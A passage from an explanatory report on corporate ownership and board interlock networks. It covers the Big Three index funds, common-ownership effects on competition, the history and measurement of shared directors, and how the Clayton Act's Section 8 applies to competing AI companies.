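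The study leaves open the most important question, which is whether the core acts together. Vitali and colleagues say that no research had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. They consider it "not an unlikely scenario", because smaller cross-shareholdings have affected competition among airlines, car makers and steel companies. Faust replies that the banks in the core compete fiercely, and calls it absurd to suppose that car makers stop competing because the same funds hold shares in all of them.

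A dense core can also form without a plan. In Pakistan Today's *The capitalist network that runs the world*, a reprint of a 2011 magazine article, the complexity researcher George Sugihara explains that newcomers to any network tend to connect to members that already have many connections. Vitali and colleagues note that this process alone does not produce a bow-tie. The origin of the shape remains unexplained, but that is not evidence of coordination.

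### The network through the financial crisis

The 2007 data soon went out of date. Lehman Brothers, ranked 34th, went bankrupt in September 2008, and BlackRock, which was not in the top 50, bought Barclays' fund management arm in 2009. To see what persisted, Glattfelder and Battiston (2019), in *The Architecture of Power*, built a network for each year from 2007 to 2012. These networks were no longer limited to transnational corporations and the owners and companies linked to them, so they had 16.6 million nodes in 2007 and 35.8 million in 2012.

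They also replaced network control with an influence index. For each shareholder, a program follows every chain of ownership downwards and adds up the revenue of the companies it reaches, multiplied by the stakes along the way. It ends a chain when it would reach the same company twice, or when the indirect stake falls below 0.1%. Suppose an investor owns half of A and half of B, A and B own the other halves of each other, and each has revenue of 1. The investor's index is 1.5, made up of 0.5 + 0.5 for the direct stakes and 0.25 + 0.25 for the stakes through the other company. This is less than the full 2 that the investor has a claim to as the only outside owner, because the index is designed to be a lower bound.

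When Glattfelder and Battiston measure the influence of a group of shareholders, they ignore ties within the group to avoid counting the same revenue more than once. They define a "super-entity" as the 5% of core members with the highest individual scores. In 2007 this group had 146 members and potential influence over 19.7% of all revenue in the network. By 2012 it had 123 members and potential influence over 16.0%. These percentages are shares of actual revenue, so they can't be compared with the earlier study's 38.37%, which is a share of summed control scores.

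The crisis changed which firms were most prominent more than it changed the network's structure. The core lost about a quarter of its members between 2008 and 2009, but 70 firms stayed in the super-entity in all six years. Barclays fell from first place to ninth by influence, while BlackRock led from 2009 onwards, with potential influence over $2.2 trillion of revenue in 2012. Vanguard, another American fund manager, came second that year, followed by the Norwegian government and the agency that holds China's state companies. A company's revenue was a poor guide to its influence, since only 16 of the top 100 companies by revenue were also in the top 100 by influence.

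Individual positions are somewhat uncertain, partly because missing shareholder data meant that between 17% and 19% of revenue could not be assigned to any owner. Positions also depend on the measure used. *The Bow-Tie Centrality* (Glattfelder, 2019) compared the influence index with three algebraic measures on 64,266 nodes from the 2012 network. The algebraic rankings largely agreed with one another, but the influence index produced a markedly different ranking. A super-entity chosen by another measure would probably have partly different members.

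Like the earlier measures, the influence index captures only potential power. Glattfelder and Battiston add that shareholders may use this power out of public view.

### The three largest index fund managers

BlackRock's rise was part of a wider shift from funds that pick shares to index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three American firms that dominate this business, are often called the Big Three. In *Hidden power of the Big Three*, Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo (2017) mapped the firms' American holdings and found that together they were the largest shareholder in 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and in at least 40% of all listed American companies. In *The New Permanent Universal Owners*, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2020) extended the mapping to Europe and Japan.

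The result pools the stakes of three competing firms, and a pooled stake measures control only if its holders vote alike. CORPNET, the Amsterdam research group behind the 2017 study, reports that the Big Three do coordinate their voting. The evidence is clearest for coordination within each firm, where a central team votes the shares of many funds. Even coordination within a firm has become more complicated, since Vanguard announced in 2025 that it would divide its funds between two advisers with separate voting teams.

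The large AI suppliers and developers fit the general pattern. In 2025, Vanguard held roughly 8 to 9% of the ordinary voting shares of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, and BlackRock held roughly 6 to 8%. State Street held around 4%, so the three together held close to a fifth of those shares in each company.

The Big Three's share of the votes cast is larger than their share of the stock, because many small shareholders do not vote. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) found that the Big Three cast an average of about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and estimated from past trends that this could reach 40% within two decades. At 40%, the three would need only a few allies to win any ordinary vote if they voted together.

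Mallow (2019), then a senior BlackRock executive, noted that some scholars fear these holdings will give index fund managers control of public companies, and others fear that the fund managers will leave company managers unsupervised. Much of this disagreement comes from the fact that an index fund cannot sell a company's shares while the company remains in the index. Fichtner and colleagues argue that this gives the Big Three a stronger reason to influence management, but Faust argues that it weakens them because they can't threaten to sell. He adds that index funds compete on low fees, so they have little to spend on supervision. In 2014, BlackRock had 20 people to cover voting at about 15,000 shareholder meetings a year, or about 750 meetings each.

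The voting records mostly support the second view. CORPNET reports that the Big Three generally side with management, except in elections of directors. According to figures that Glattfelder and Battiston cite, BlackRock voted against management on 10% of nearly 130,000 proposals in 2012. In 50 contested board elections between 2009 and 2013, it backed 34% of the dissident candidates, so it can help to replace directors when someone else starts the contest. Its support for shareholder proposals also changes with the political climate. By its own count, BlackRock backed 47% of those on environmental and social issues in the year to June 2021, but only about 4% three years later.

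Votes may understate shareholders' influence, because a manager who expects to lose a vote can give way beforehand. CORPNET describes private meetings as an important channel of influence, and suggests that executives adopt the Big Three's wishes without being asked. This "hidden power" is plausible but very hard to test, because a company that quietly complies and one that ignores its shareholders would have similar voting records. Regulation also limits influence through private meetings. In February 2025, US Securities and Exchange Commission staff warned that large investors who tie their votes to specific demands could lose access to a simpler form of disclosure. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly paused their meetings with companies.

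The managers' clients own the money behind all these votes. In *The New Mandate Owners*, Shenkar, Heemskerk and Fichtner argue that this hardly reduces the managers' power, because voting is the essence of corporate power and the managers hold the votes. That is right as long as clients leave the voting to the manager. Since 2022, BlackRock has let some clients choose how to vote their part of a fund, and a map of control should assign those shares' votes according to the client's choice.

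### Does common ownership weaken competition?

Common ownership means that the same investor holds shares in competing companies. If one airline cuts its fares, it may gain passengers from another, but an investor with equal stakes in both loses on one what it gains on the other. The investor would prefer that neither cut fares. Economists express this by assuming that company j maximises its own profit plus a fraction κ_jk of the profit of each rival k:

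κ_jk = Σ_i C_ij W_ik / Σ_i C_ij W_ij

As before, W stands for stakes and C for control. The numerator is large when the investors who control j also own much of k.

Suppose a fund owns 20% of each of two airlines, and control is proportional to shares. If each airline also has a separate owner with the other 80%, κ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) = 6%. If the other 80% instead belongs to many tiny shareholders, each in only one airline, their squared stakes are negligible and κ = 0.04 / 0.04 = 100%. The two airlines should then behave as if they had merged, although the holders of 80% of each airline's shares would gain from competition. The theory depends heavily on the assumption that small shareholders have no influence.

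Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tested it on American air routes from 2001 to 2014, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). The standard measure of concentration in a market is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. They added a term for common ownership,

Σ_j Σ_k≠j s_j s_k κ_jk,

where s_j is airline j's market share on the route in per cent. For two airlines with half the passengers each, the standard measure is 5,000. The extra term is 294 in the first example above and 5,000 in the second, which brings the total to 10,000, the value for a monopoly. On routes where this term rose, fares tended to rise as well. Azar and colleagues estimated that fares were 3 to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They found a similar relation when they used only the changes in ownership caused by BlackRock's purchase of Barclays' fund arm, a deal that had little to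 do with airlines.

Other economists found the same correlation but explained it differently. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) split the extra term into its parts and found that the market shares produced the correlation, not the ownership stakes. This is a serious problem for the original explanation, because fares and market shares affect each other for many reasons unrelated to shareholders. The result also depended on who was assumed to control airlines during bankruptcies, which were common in those years. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017) used a different model of airline pricing and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

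Results from other industries are mixed. Glattfelder and Battiston cite a study of American banks that linked common ownership to higher fees and worse deposit rates. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies taking account of their shareholders' other holdings.

Nobody has shown that index funds ask airlines to raise fares. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) propose a way that funds could affect fares without communicating with airlines. A shareholder with stakes in all competitors has less reason to insist on strong performance pay, and executives with weaker incentives work less hard to cut costs and win customers. Antón and colleagues found that executive pay depended less on performance where common ownership was higher. If this is the mechanism, competition could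 weaken without anyone intending it.

Newer research shows more clearly how far common ownership has spread than what effects it has. *Common Ownership around the World* (2026) covers 61,649 companies in 49 countries from 2005 to 2019. It finds that common ownership rose worldwide, and that levels were two to four times as high in the United States as in most other countries and three times as high among the largest third of companies. The growth of institutional investment, especially the widening holdings of the Big Three, explains much of the increase.

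Texas and other states sued the Big Three in November 2024, alleging that they used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling shows only that such a case is legally possible. Besides common ownership, the states cite climate commitments and pressure on management as evidence of a plan. The evidence up to 2026 does not prove the general claim that shared index fund owners raise prices.

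### Where founders can outvote the funds

These findings apply to some AI companies more than others. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have one vote per share, so the Big Three's share of the votes matches their share of the stock. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so the funds cannot win an ordinary vote against them even if every other outside shareholder joins in. Anthropic's new public shareholders are in a similar position because the special share described earlier carries 50.1% of the votes.

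The invented laboratory from the first section, whose founder has 61% of the votes but 5% of the shares, shows how much this changes the calculation. Suppose that an index fund owns 200 of the other investors' 650 voting shares, giving it 20% of the economic rights and 12% of the votes. The fund also owns 20% of a rival, in which neither the founder nor the supplier has a stake. If control is proportional to votes and the remaining shareholders are too small to matter, κ is 44%, so the laboratory should give the rival's profits almost half as much weight as its own. But the founder can always outvote the fund, so under the majority rule the founder has all the control and κ is zero.

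For a company with a controlling founder, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the founder owns shares in rivals. The fund's stake still shows who gains if AI companies prosper, and its votes would become important if the founder sold shares or the special voting rights expired.

The airline study would also be hard to repeat for AI. Azar and colleagues could compare thousands of routes with different mixes of airlines, while AI developers sell much the same models everywhere at published prices. With so few companies and so little variation between markets, researchers could not tell from shareholder lists alone which of many possible causes had raised prices.

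## What do shared directors reveal about power?

Companies without a common shareholder can still share a director. This link is called a board interlock. Investigators used interlocks to map corporate power long before anyone could trace millions of shareholdings, because printed directories listed each board's members.

### The money trust

In 1912 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Arsène Pujo, examined whether a few bankers controlled American credit. One of its exhibits, described in the House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Money Trust Investigation* (1912), was a table with an X for each board seat. The rows listed partners and directors of 18 financial institutions, including J. P. Morgan & Co., and the columns listed large banks, insurers, railways, manufacturers and utilities. The 180 people in the rows held 746 directorships in 134 corporations,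 which had combined resources or capitalisation of $25.3 billion.

This sum includes the whole of every company in which a listed person held even one seat. It therefore measures how far the bankers' contacts reached, but not what they could decide. The investigators also left out partners and directors who had no seats in the listed corporations, so the average of four seats per person doesn't show how many a typical banker held.

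The directorship counts for individual institutions also don't show who controlled whom. People from the Guaranty Trust Company held 160 directorships, and Morgan partners held only 63. But Guaranty's stock was in a voting trust, an arrangement in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees. Morgan had two of the three trustees, so it could outvote everyone else in choosing Guaranty's board.

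Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, made the findings famous in *Other People's Money*. He concentrated on Morgan, its trust companies, the First National Bank and the National City Bank, whose people held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. He thought even this count understated their power because it left out smaller companies, many subsidiaries, and boards on which other people represented the bankers.

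But Brandeis also used evidence beyond directorships. He called them "ephemeral", since the next board election could end them, and described how the three firms secured their position by buying shares and setting up voting trusts. He also quoted the committee's finding that the leading bankers had an understanding not to take one another's customers, which is evidence of coordination that a table of directors could not have supplied.

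Congress banned competitors from sharing directors in 1914, and many bankers resigned their board seats that year, but the network stayed closely connected. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) cites figures for about 140 large companies. The number of people on six or more of their boards fell from 27 in 1912 to 14 in 1919, but the share of companies within three interlocks of the most central one rose from 82% to 86%.

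### Why do boards overlap?

Brandeis argued that banks used shared directors to control companies that needed capital. The bankers on these companies' boards watched over the loans and steered the business. This account fits the early twentieth century best. By the 1960s, Chu and Davis note, banks were central to the network mainly because the chief executives of other large companies sat on the banks' boards. A banker on a steel company's board may be supervising a borrower, while a steel executive on a bank's board may be giving advice or hoping for cheaper loans. Both cases appear on a map as the same line between two companies, so a useful map also records each director's main employer.

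Another explanation is that a company depends on a scarce input and invites someone from the supplier onto its board, hoping for better information and more reliable deliveries. In that case, the shared director is a sign of a dependence that existed before the appointment and would continue if the director left.

Sociologists who study elites are more interested in the directors than in the companies. Michael Useem, who studied American and British boards around 1980, described an "inner circle" of people with several board seats who sponsored newcomers and nudged them towards suitable political views. Domhoff doubts a related theory that top executives used bank boards to settle disputes and form common policies. *The policy-planning capacity of the American corporate community* (Mills and Domhoff, 2023) argues that since at least the mid-1930s business leaders have worked out general policies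 through a separate planning process that includes policy-oriented nonprofits. If so, they could cooperate politically without many shared directors.

Companies may share directors because good ones are scarce, but skill seems to be only part of the explanation. Chu and Davis tested this on the S&P 1500, an index of 1,500 listed American companies, from 1997 to 2010. Directors of larger companies were more likely to gain further seats, but directors of better-performing companies were not, once Chu and Davis allowed for their connections. Company performance is, however, a crude measure of a director's skill. White men who had studied at Harvard, Yale, Princeton or Stanford were about a third more likely than other directors to gain a seat.

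In *What Do Interlocks Do?*, Mizruchi (1996) reviewed these and other explanations for shared directors, such as collusion and directors' own career ambitions. One appointment can have several motives, so a link alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

### From people to companies

Researchers still start from a table like Pujo's, with a 1 for each board seat and a 0 elsewhere. Here is one for four invented people and companies.

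| Director | Bank | Laboratory | Chip maker | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cho | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If T_pi is the entry for person p and company i, the number of directors that companies i and j share is

A_ij = Σ_p T_pi T_pj.

For the bank and the laboratory this gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, because Ana and Ben sit on both boards. The chip maker shares one director with each of the other three companies, and the retailer shares none with the bank or the laboratory. Multiplying rows instead of columns gives the network of people who sit on boards together.

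A person on k boards links every pair of them, which makes k(k − 1)/2 links. One person on five boards therefore creates ten links, while five people who each sit on two boards create only five, although they hold twice as many seats. Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine large companies' boards in 2000, created 36 links. When someone on five boards leaves one, four links disappear.

The conversion also loses information. Ana alone links the bank, the laboratory and the chip maker in a triangle. Three people with two seats each would produce the same triangle, but none of them would attend all three companies' meetings. *The relevance of higher-order ties* (2024) avoids this problem by treating each director as one tie that joins all of that person's companies. *Directors' Social and Financial Capital* instead recommends keeping people and companies as two kinds of node in the same network.

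Neither format shows how much influence a shared director has over a board's decisions. The average S&P 1500 board had between nine and ten members in 2010, so one shared director had roughly a tenth of the votes.

### What would chance produce?

Interlock networks contain many triangles, which can look like the work of a clique. The usual measure is the clustering coefficient,

C = 3 × (number of triangles) / (number of connected triples),

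where a connected triple is a node together with two of its neighbours. In the example, the bank and the laboratory are each at the centre of one triple and the chip maker is at the centre of three. With one triangle, C = 3/5 = 0.6. This is a high value, but Ana's three seats are enough to explain it.

A null model can show how much clustering to expect by chance. Board seats are easier to shuffle than shareholdings, since a seat has no purchase price. In *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (2001), Newman, Strogatz and Watts connected people and boards at random, keeping the number of seats per person and the size of each board fixed. They compared the result with the boards of 914 of the Fortune 1000, the American companies with the highest revenues, as of 1999.

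The model predicted a clustering coefficient of 0.590 for the network of directors, and the real value was 0.588. It predicted an average of 14.5 colleagues per director, and the real average was 14.4. Film actors, by contrast, were more than twice as clustered as the same model predicted. The directors' network is highly clustered, but no more than the sizes of the boards and the number of seats each person holds imply.

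The model did worse at predicting how many other boards each board was linked to. More boards than expected had very many links or very few, apparently because directors with many seats tend to sit with others who have many seats. *The Small World of Corporate Boards* (Conyon and Muldoon, 2006) found the same tendency, and found that boards were no more "clubby" than would be expected by chance.

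These results do not show that power is widely spread. Newman and colleagues kept the number of seats per person, so they took as given that some people sit on many boards and tested only how those people were arranged. Robins and Alexander (2004), in *Small Worlds Among Interlocking Directors*, proposed comparing the network of people and boards with simulated ones under chosen constraints. In the version described in Broadstreet's *The Small World of Corporations and the Corporate Elite in American History*, the simulated networks have the same number of people, boards and seats as the real one, and everyone has at least one seat. Because the number of seats per person can vary, this version can also reveal an unusual number of people who sit on many boards.

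*Interlocking Directorates as an Interorganizational Strategy* (Zajac, 1988) estimates how many links between competitors to expect by chance. Suppose that 100 companies include five rivals. The rivals make up 10 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so if 100 links were placed at random, an average of 0.2 would connect two rivals. Two such links would be ten times the expected number. This excess would still need an explanation, because it could arise simply from all five companies wanting directors who know their industry.

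### Errors in the records

All these measures depend on identifying people and companies correctly. Garcia-Bernardo and Takes (2016), in *The Effects of Data Quality on the Analysis of Corporate Board Interlock*, tested the Orbis database, which Vitali and colleagues had also used. They chose Sweden because its records are unusually complete. The largest connected part of the Swedish network had 94,496 companies and 1,050,907 links, an average of 22 per company. Most of these links were between legal entities of the same corporate group. If a group gives 20 subsidiaries the same three directors, linking every pair of companies that share a director produces 190 links between companies that are really one business.

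Garcia-Bernardo and Takes first merged companies that had identical boards and either the same ultimate owner or none. They then merged companies that shared at least half of their directors and had similar positions in the network. This left 50,733 companies and 139,173 links, or 5.5 per company. To test the errors' effect, they simulated information that spreads from company to company like an infection. The information reached 74% of the companies in the original network and 63% in the corrected one.

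The second merger doesn't require a common owner, which is a drawback for studies of control. It could combine two independent companies with almost the same board into one node, hiding the strongest kind of interlock. Checking who owns each company before merging would avoid this.

Missing companies cause other errors. In Orbis, the average Mexican company looks larger than the average American one because many small Mexican companies are missing. *Where is the global corporate elite?* (2016) rates the North American data as only moderate in quality and warns that its results may understate the role of the United States.

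Mistaken identities can be just as harmful. Chu and Davis found thousands of inconsistencies in the dataset researchers most often use for American boards. If a database splits a person with five board seats into two people with three and two, the ten links between those boards fall to four. If it confuses two people with the same name, it creates links that don't exist. Researchers who study only a few AI companies can check every director by hand.

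### How takeover defences spread

The best-known evidence that directors carry practices from one board to another concerns the poison pill, a takeover defence that lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires a large stake. Gerald Davis studied how it spread through the Fortune 500 between 1984 and 1989, comparing companies by how many interlocks they had with earlier adopters. According to Chu and Davis, one interlock raised the rate of adoption by about 60%, and three more than doubled it. Companies with six had the highest rate, about 2.5 times the baseline.

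Counting only earlier adopters helps to establish the order of events, but it doesn't prove that directors caused the spread. The higher adoption rate among companies with more interlocks is consistent with directors spreading the poison pill. But companies that share directors may also be similar in size, fear the same bidders or hire the same lawyers, and those similarities could produce the same pattern. Boards could also have learned about the pill from newspapers.

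Evidence on politics has the same weakness. Val Burris studied the campaign donations of American executives in 1980. The percentage that went to Republicans differed by 24 points on average between two executives on the same board, and by 34 points between executives in general. Executives who shared a board were also more alike in their donations than those who worked in the same industry or state. But this may be partly because boards recruit people whose politics they already like.

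### The end of the inner circle

The network in which Davis and Burris found these effects has since become sparser. Seventeen people each sat on six or more S&P 1500 boards in 2000, and another 44 sat on five. By 2010, nobody sat on six and only 11 people sat on five. The average company's number of links fell from 7.1 to 5.0, and the average distance between two companies grew from 4.2 steps to 5.0. *Corporate America's old boys' club is dead*, published in The Conversation, reports that six of JPMorgan Chase's 15 directors sat on at least five boards in 2001, while in 2016 none sat on more than four.

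Chu and Davis trace the change to how boards chose new directors. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another. By 2009 the figure was 0.66. The shift came abruptly between 2002 and 2003, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors began to see people with many seats as too busy to do the job well.

Chu and Davis tested this explanation by simulating the appointments from 1997 onwards. The simulated distances came close to those observed in 2010 when they used each year's hiring preferences, but barely grew when they held the preferences at their earlier levels. Changes in board size could not explain the decline, since the average board lost only 0.3 members between 2000 and 2010.

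They also simulated how the poison pill would spread on the 1982 and 2010 networks if each interlock had the same effect. After 20 quarters, 62% of companies had adopted it on the 1982 network and 50% on the 2010 network. Halfway through, two thirds of new adopters on the 1982 network had interlocks with at least three earlier adopters, compared with a quarter on the 2010 network. The simulation assumes that Davis's original effect was causal, so it shows only how much less influence could spread through the thinner 2010 network.

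Nearly 85% of S&P 1500 companies still shared at least one director with another in the early 2010s, but the small group of people with seats on many boards had mostly disappeared. Singh (2023) extended the analysis beyond 2010 and found that women and non-American directors had become better connected.

Even at its height, the network of shared directors was a doubtful guide to power. The companies with the most interlocks in 2000 were the food company Sara Lee and the insurer Allstate, with 37 each. Chase Manhattan, one of the largest American banks, had 33. Sara Lee's directors could hear news from many boardrooms, but the interlocks gave the company no votes in them.

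### Do shared directors cause anything?

If two companies sign a supply contract, then appoint the same director, and later begin to make similar products, the director may have carried ideas between them, or the contract may have led to both the appointment and the similarity. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Boards Lead to Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Innovation* (2023) acknowledges this problem in a study of nearly 500,000 pairs of American companies from 2003 to 2019. The study looks for knowledge flows by checking whether one company's patents cite or resemble the other's. This tests the supposed mechanism more directly than comparing profits would, but companies that work on the same problem may cite each other anyway.

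Controlling for other ties between the companies is one way to separate the two explanations. Gopalan, Li and Žaldokas (2026) studied newly formed board connections between companies that sell competing products, and interpreted the effects as coordination in the product market. The effects remained when they controlled for other relationships between the companies, and were stronger where the two shared customers and therefore had more to gain from coordination. However, such controls cover only relationships that appear in the data, and companies choose when to form a new connection.

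Connections that end for outside reasons provide a better test. *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation* (Poberejsky, 2023) uses cases in which a shared director died or lost a seat because the whole board was dismissed in a merger. When a company lost a director who also sat on a rival's board, its return on assets fell within a year by about 3 percentage points, roughly a quarter of its earnings, and stayed lower. The fall came from losing the link to the rival rather than from simply losing a director.

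Deaths provide clearer evidence than mergers, because a merger can also change the competition a company faces, so some of the lost profit might have nothing to do with the director. In a conference discussion of the paper, Ederer (2024) praised the use of mergers but found the size of the effects surprising.

Poberejsky argues that a shared director steers rivals away from each other's projects. Patent data support this, since rivals that lost a shared director moved into more similar areas of technology and produced fewer patents. Poberejsky estimates that such links raise the number of patents by 17% and their quality by 30%. Links had no such effect between rivals with different technologies, or between companies with similar technologies that did not compete. If the gains came simply from having well-connected directors, those companies would probably have benefited too.

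Cabezon and Hoberg reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied more than 4,800 public companies from 1990 to 2019, according to Virginia Tech (2025). Where many competitors shared directors, companies spent more on research but had weaker patents, more similar products and lower returns. Cabezon and Hoberg think directors leak ideas, and they found that technology spread most where directors faced weaker legal consequences for leaks. This evidence is useful because a single company can't choose the law to suit its board.

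The two studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Poberejsky follows the loss of one link, while Cabezon and Hoberg measure how densely a whole group of competitors is connected. One shared director might help two companies avoid competing with each other, but ideas might spread throughout the group when there are many. This does not fully reconcile the findings on profits, and the average effect of sharing directors with rivals remains uncertain.

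The companies' behaviour suggests that they value these links. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Poberejsky reports that companies that lost a link to a rival tended to appoint new directors who restored one. This would be less likely if the links were only a by-product of hiring capable people, although industry experience could again explain some of the pattern.

Only records of what people said and did can show whether a director passed on information or influenced a decision. Poberejsky's paper opens with an email in which Steve Jobs of Apple asked Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and sat on Apple's board, to stop something Google's recruiters were doing. The email is direct evidence that Jobs tried to influence a rival's conduct, but it does not prove that the board seat was necessary, since one chief executive can write to another without sharing a board. Proving that the request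 depended on Schmidt's seat would require minutes, other messages or testimony.

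## Do competing AI companies share directors?

Eric Schmidt resigned from Apple's board in August 2009 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, objected to him serving on it while he ran Google. The FTC did not need to prove that the arrangement had caused harm, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914 after the money-trust investigation, forbids anyone to serve as a director or officer of two competitors.

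### What Section 8 forbids

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Under GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, officers count only if the board chooses them, and the ban excludes banks and trust companies. Both companies must also have more than $54.4 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, the threshold given in the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026).

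Two such companies may still share a director if they compete very little. Either company must earn less than $5.44 million a year from the competing products, or those products must make up less than 2% of at least one company's sales or less than 4% of each company's sales.

The 2% exemption could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a laboratory sells only AI models, and a technology group with $500 billion in sales earns $8 billion from competing models. That is 1.6% of the group's sales, so the two could legally share a director even though the group competes with everything the laboratory sells. The exemption would not help two companies that earn most of their revenue from models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

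It is also unclear how the law treats corporate groups. In *Anticompetitive Directors*, a November 2025 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, Miles, Lemley and Van Loo note that some courts have refused to treat two parent companies as competitors merely because their subsidiaries compete. One appeals court instead looked at how far the parent controlled the subsidiary's business, but the Supreme Court later reversed that ruling on other grounds. The question affects Alphabet, whose AI business belongs to its subsidiary Google.

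A director who was eligible when elected may stay on both boards for a year if the companies later become competitors. After that, the companies cannot defend the link by showing that prices stayed low. In a 1953 case against Sears, a federal court explained that Congress wanted to prevent antitrust violations by removing the opportunity for them. Investigators therefore don't have to find out what a director said in private, but the rule also forbids harmless links.

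Enforcement has been rare and mild. The government filed fewer than 25 cases in the law's first 50 years. Usually the director resigns, and the companies keep whatever they gained in the meantime. But a resignation doesn't automatically end a lawsuit, because the Supreme Court has held that courts must consider whether the defendant is free to repeat the conduct.

Section 8 applies only to competitors, so a chip maker's executive can sit on the board of a laboratory that buys the chips, unless the two companies also sell competing products.

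Neither the European Union nor Britain has a specific ban on competitors sharing directors, according to Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023). Regulators there rely on general rules against anticompetitive agreements, so they must find an agreement or an exchange of sensitive information. British company law also requires directors to avoid conflicts of interest, but a company can authorise them. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel, after finding that Delivery Hero's minority stake in Glovo had made the coordination easier. Italy prohibits banks from sharing directors, and Miles and colleagues cite a study that found lower interest rates on loans after that ban.

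### Two people from one investor

In an investor-level interlock, one partner of a venture capital firm sits on a company's board and another partner sits on a rival's, so no individual serves both companies. US courts have not settled whether Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids this arrangement.

The Clayton Act's ban on one person serving on the boards of competing companies arguably also covers an investment firm whose partners sit on those boards. The Act counts corporations as persons, so the firm could be said to serve on both boards through its partners, who act as its deputies. A federal court in New York accepted this theory in principle in 2003, in a case about the investment firm Oaktree. The judge gave the example of a director called Gepetto who gets an associate, Pinocchio, elected to a rival's board and sends him instructions through a hidden radio. Gepetto would then in effect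 serve on both boards. But a plaintiff has to show that the directors act on the investor's behalf and not in their own right.

An Ohio court had earlier called the idea a "novel theory" that needed a full examination, and the Supreme Court has declined to rule on it. Both antitrust agencies accept the theory, and in 1994 the Justice Department used it to obtain a settlement with a trade union that had two members on the boards of competing airlines.

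Miles and colleagues think that many links made by investment firms would qualify. A firm can instruct its partners, dismiss them, and judge their work by how the company performs. But a partner who obeys the firm against the company's interest breaches their duty as a director, so few would admit to it. Miles and colleagues would therefore give most weight to the firm's power to give orders, whether or not anyone can prove that it gave any. This would make the rule far easier to enforce, but would also extend it to partners who act independently.

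When Miles and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly measured how investor-level interlocks affect competition. The nearest evidence comes from Gopalan and colleagues, who also studied rivals whose directors met on the board of a third company. After such a link formed, prices rose about a quarter as much as they did when rivals shared a director. Partners at the same investment firm meet far more often than those directors and have a common financial interest, so investor-level interlocks could have a larger effect, but this is an inference.

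### How common are these links?

Miles and colleagues made the broadest count so far. They used data from PitchBook, which sells information about investments, on 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America. The data also covered 454,334 investors and 3.8 million people with roles in companies or funds. Earlier studies had covered only listed companies.

PitchBook's staff identify competitors by researching each company and adding lists from an outside supplier. They also use search data, such as the names people type after "Uber vs.", and software that finds companies with similar descriptions. Miles and colleagues counted two companies as competitors if either appeared on the other's list. A start-up that regards Google as its main rival would therefore count as Google's competitor even if Google had never heard of it.

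| | Same person on both boards | Two people from one investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interlocks between competitors | 1,777 | 4,632 |
| Companies with at least one | 2,309 | 2,927 |
| Share of all companies | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Share of companies with five or more known directors | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Share of software companies with five or more known directors | 10.5% | 15.6% |

In total, 4,018 companies had a link of at least one kind, so 1,218 had both.

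The article's results show 1,777 interlocks, or cases of one person sitting on two rival boards, involving 2,309 companies. The article's introduction and Stanford Law School's *Award-Winning Antitrust Study Finds Competitors Share Directors Far More Often* instead give 2,309 as the number of interlocks. Lemley and Van Loo's summary in *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem* pairs 2,309 with the 8.1% figure, which refers to 1,730 of the 21,294 companies with at least five known directors.

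The true number of links could be higher, because PitchBook recorded an average of only 3.5 directors per company, while publicly listed companies have nearly 11. Miles and colleagues therefore also report results for companies with five or more recorded directors, 13.4% of which had a link of some kind. This percentage may not hold for the other companies, because those with well-documented boards are probably larger or have more professional investors, and either could lead to more links.

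False matches inflate the count. PitchBook's method is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether two listed competitors really compete. Its board lists include advisers and observers, whom Section 8 does not mention. The data also don't show how much of each company's sales comes from competing products, which a court would need to know to apply the exemptions. The 1,777 cases are therefore best treated as leads for investigators, not as proven violations. Miles and colleagues did check for links between a parent and its own subsidiary, and removing majority-owned subsidiaries lowered the 13.4% only to 12.9%. The study has no null model, so it doesn't show whether rivals share directors more often than they would by chance.

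Many of the shared directors work for investors. In 36% of the 1,777 cases, the director's employer had invested in both rivals, and in another 9% it had invested in one of them, for a total of 45%. The article's introduction gives a figure of about 65% for directors whose funds invest in the companies they serve, but this is close to the 67% who worked for any investor, including investors with no stake in either company. The 45% figure is the better measure of how many directors had employers that stood to gain from weaker competition. For investor-level interlocks, the firm had invested in both companies in 57% of cases and in one of them in 21%.

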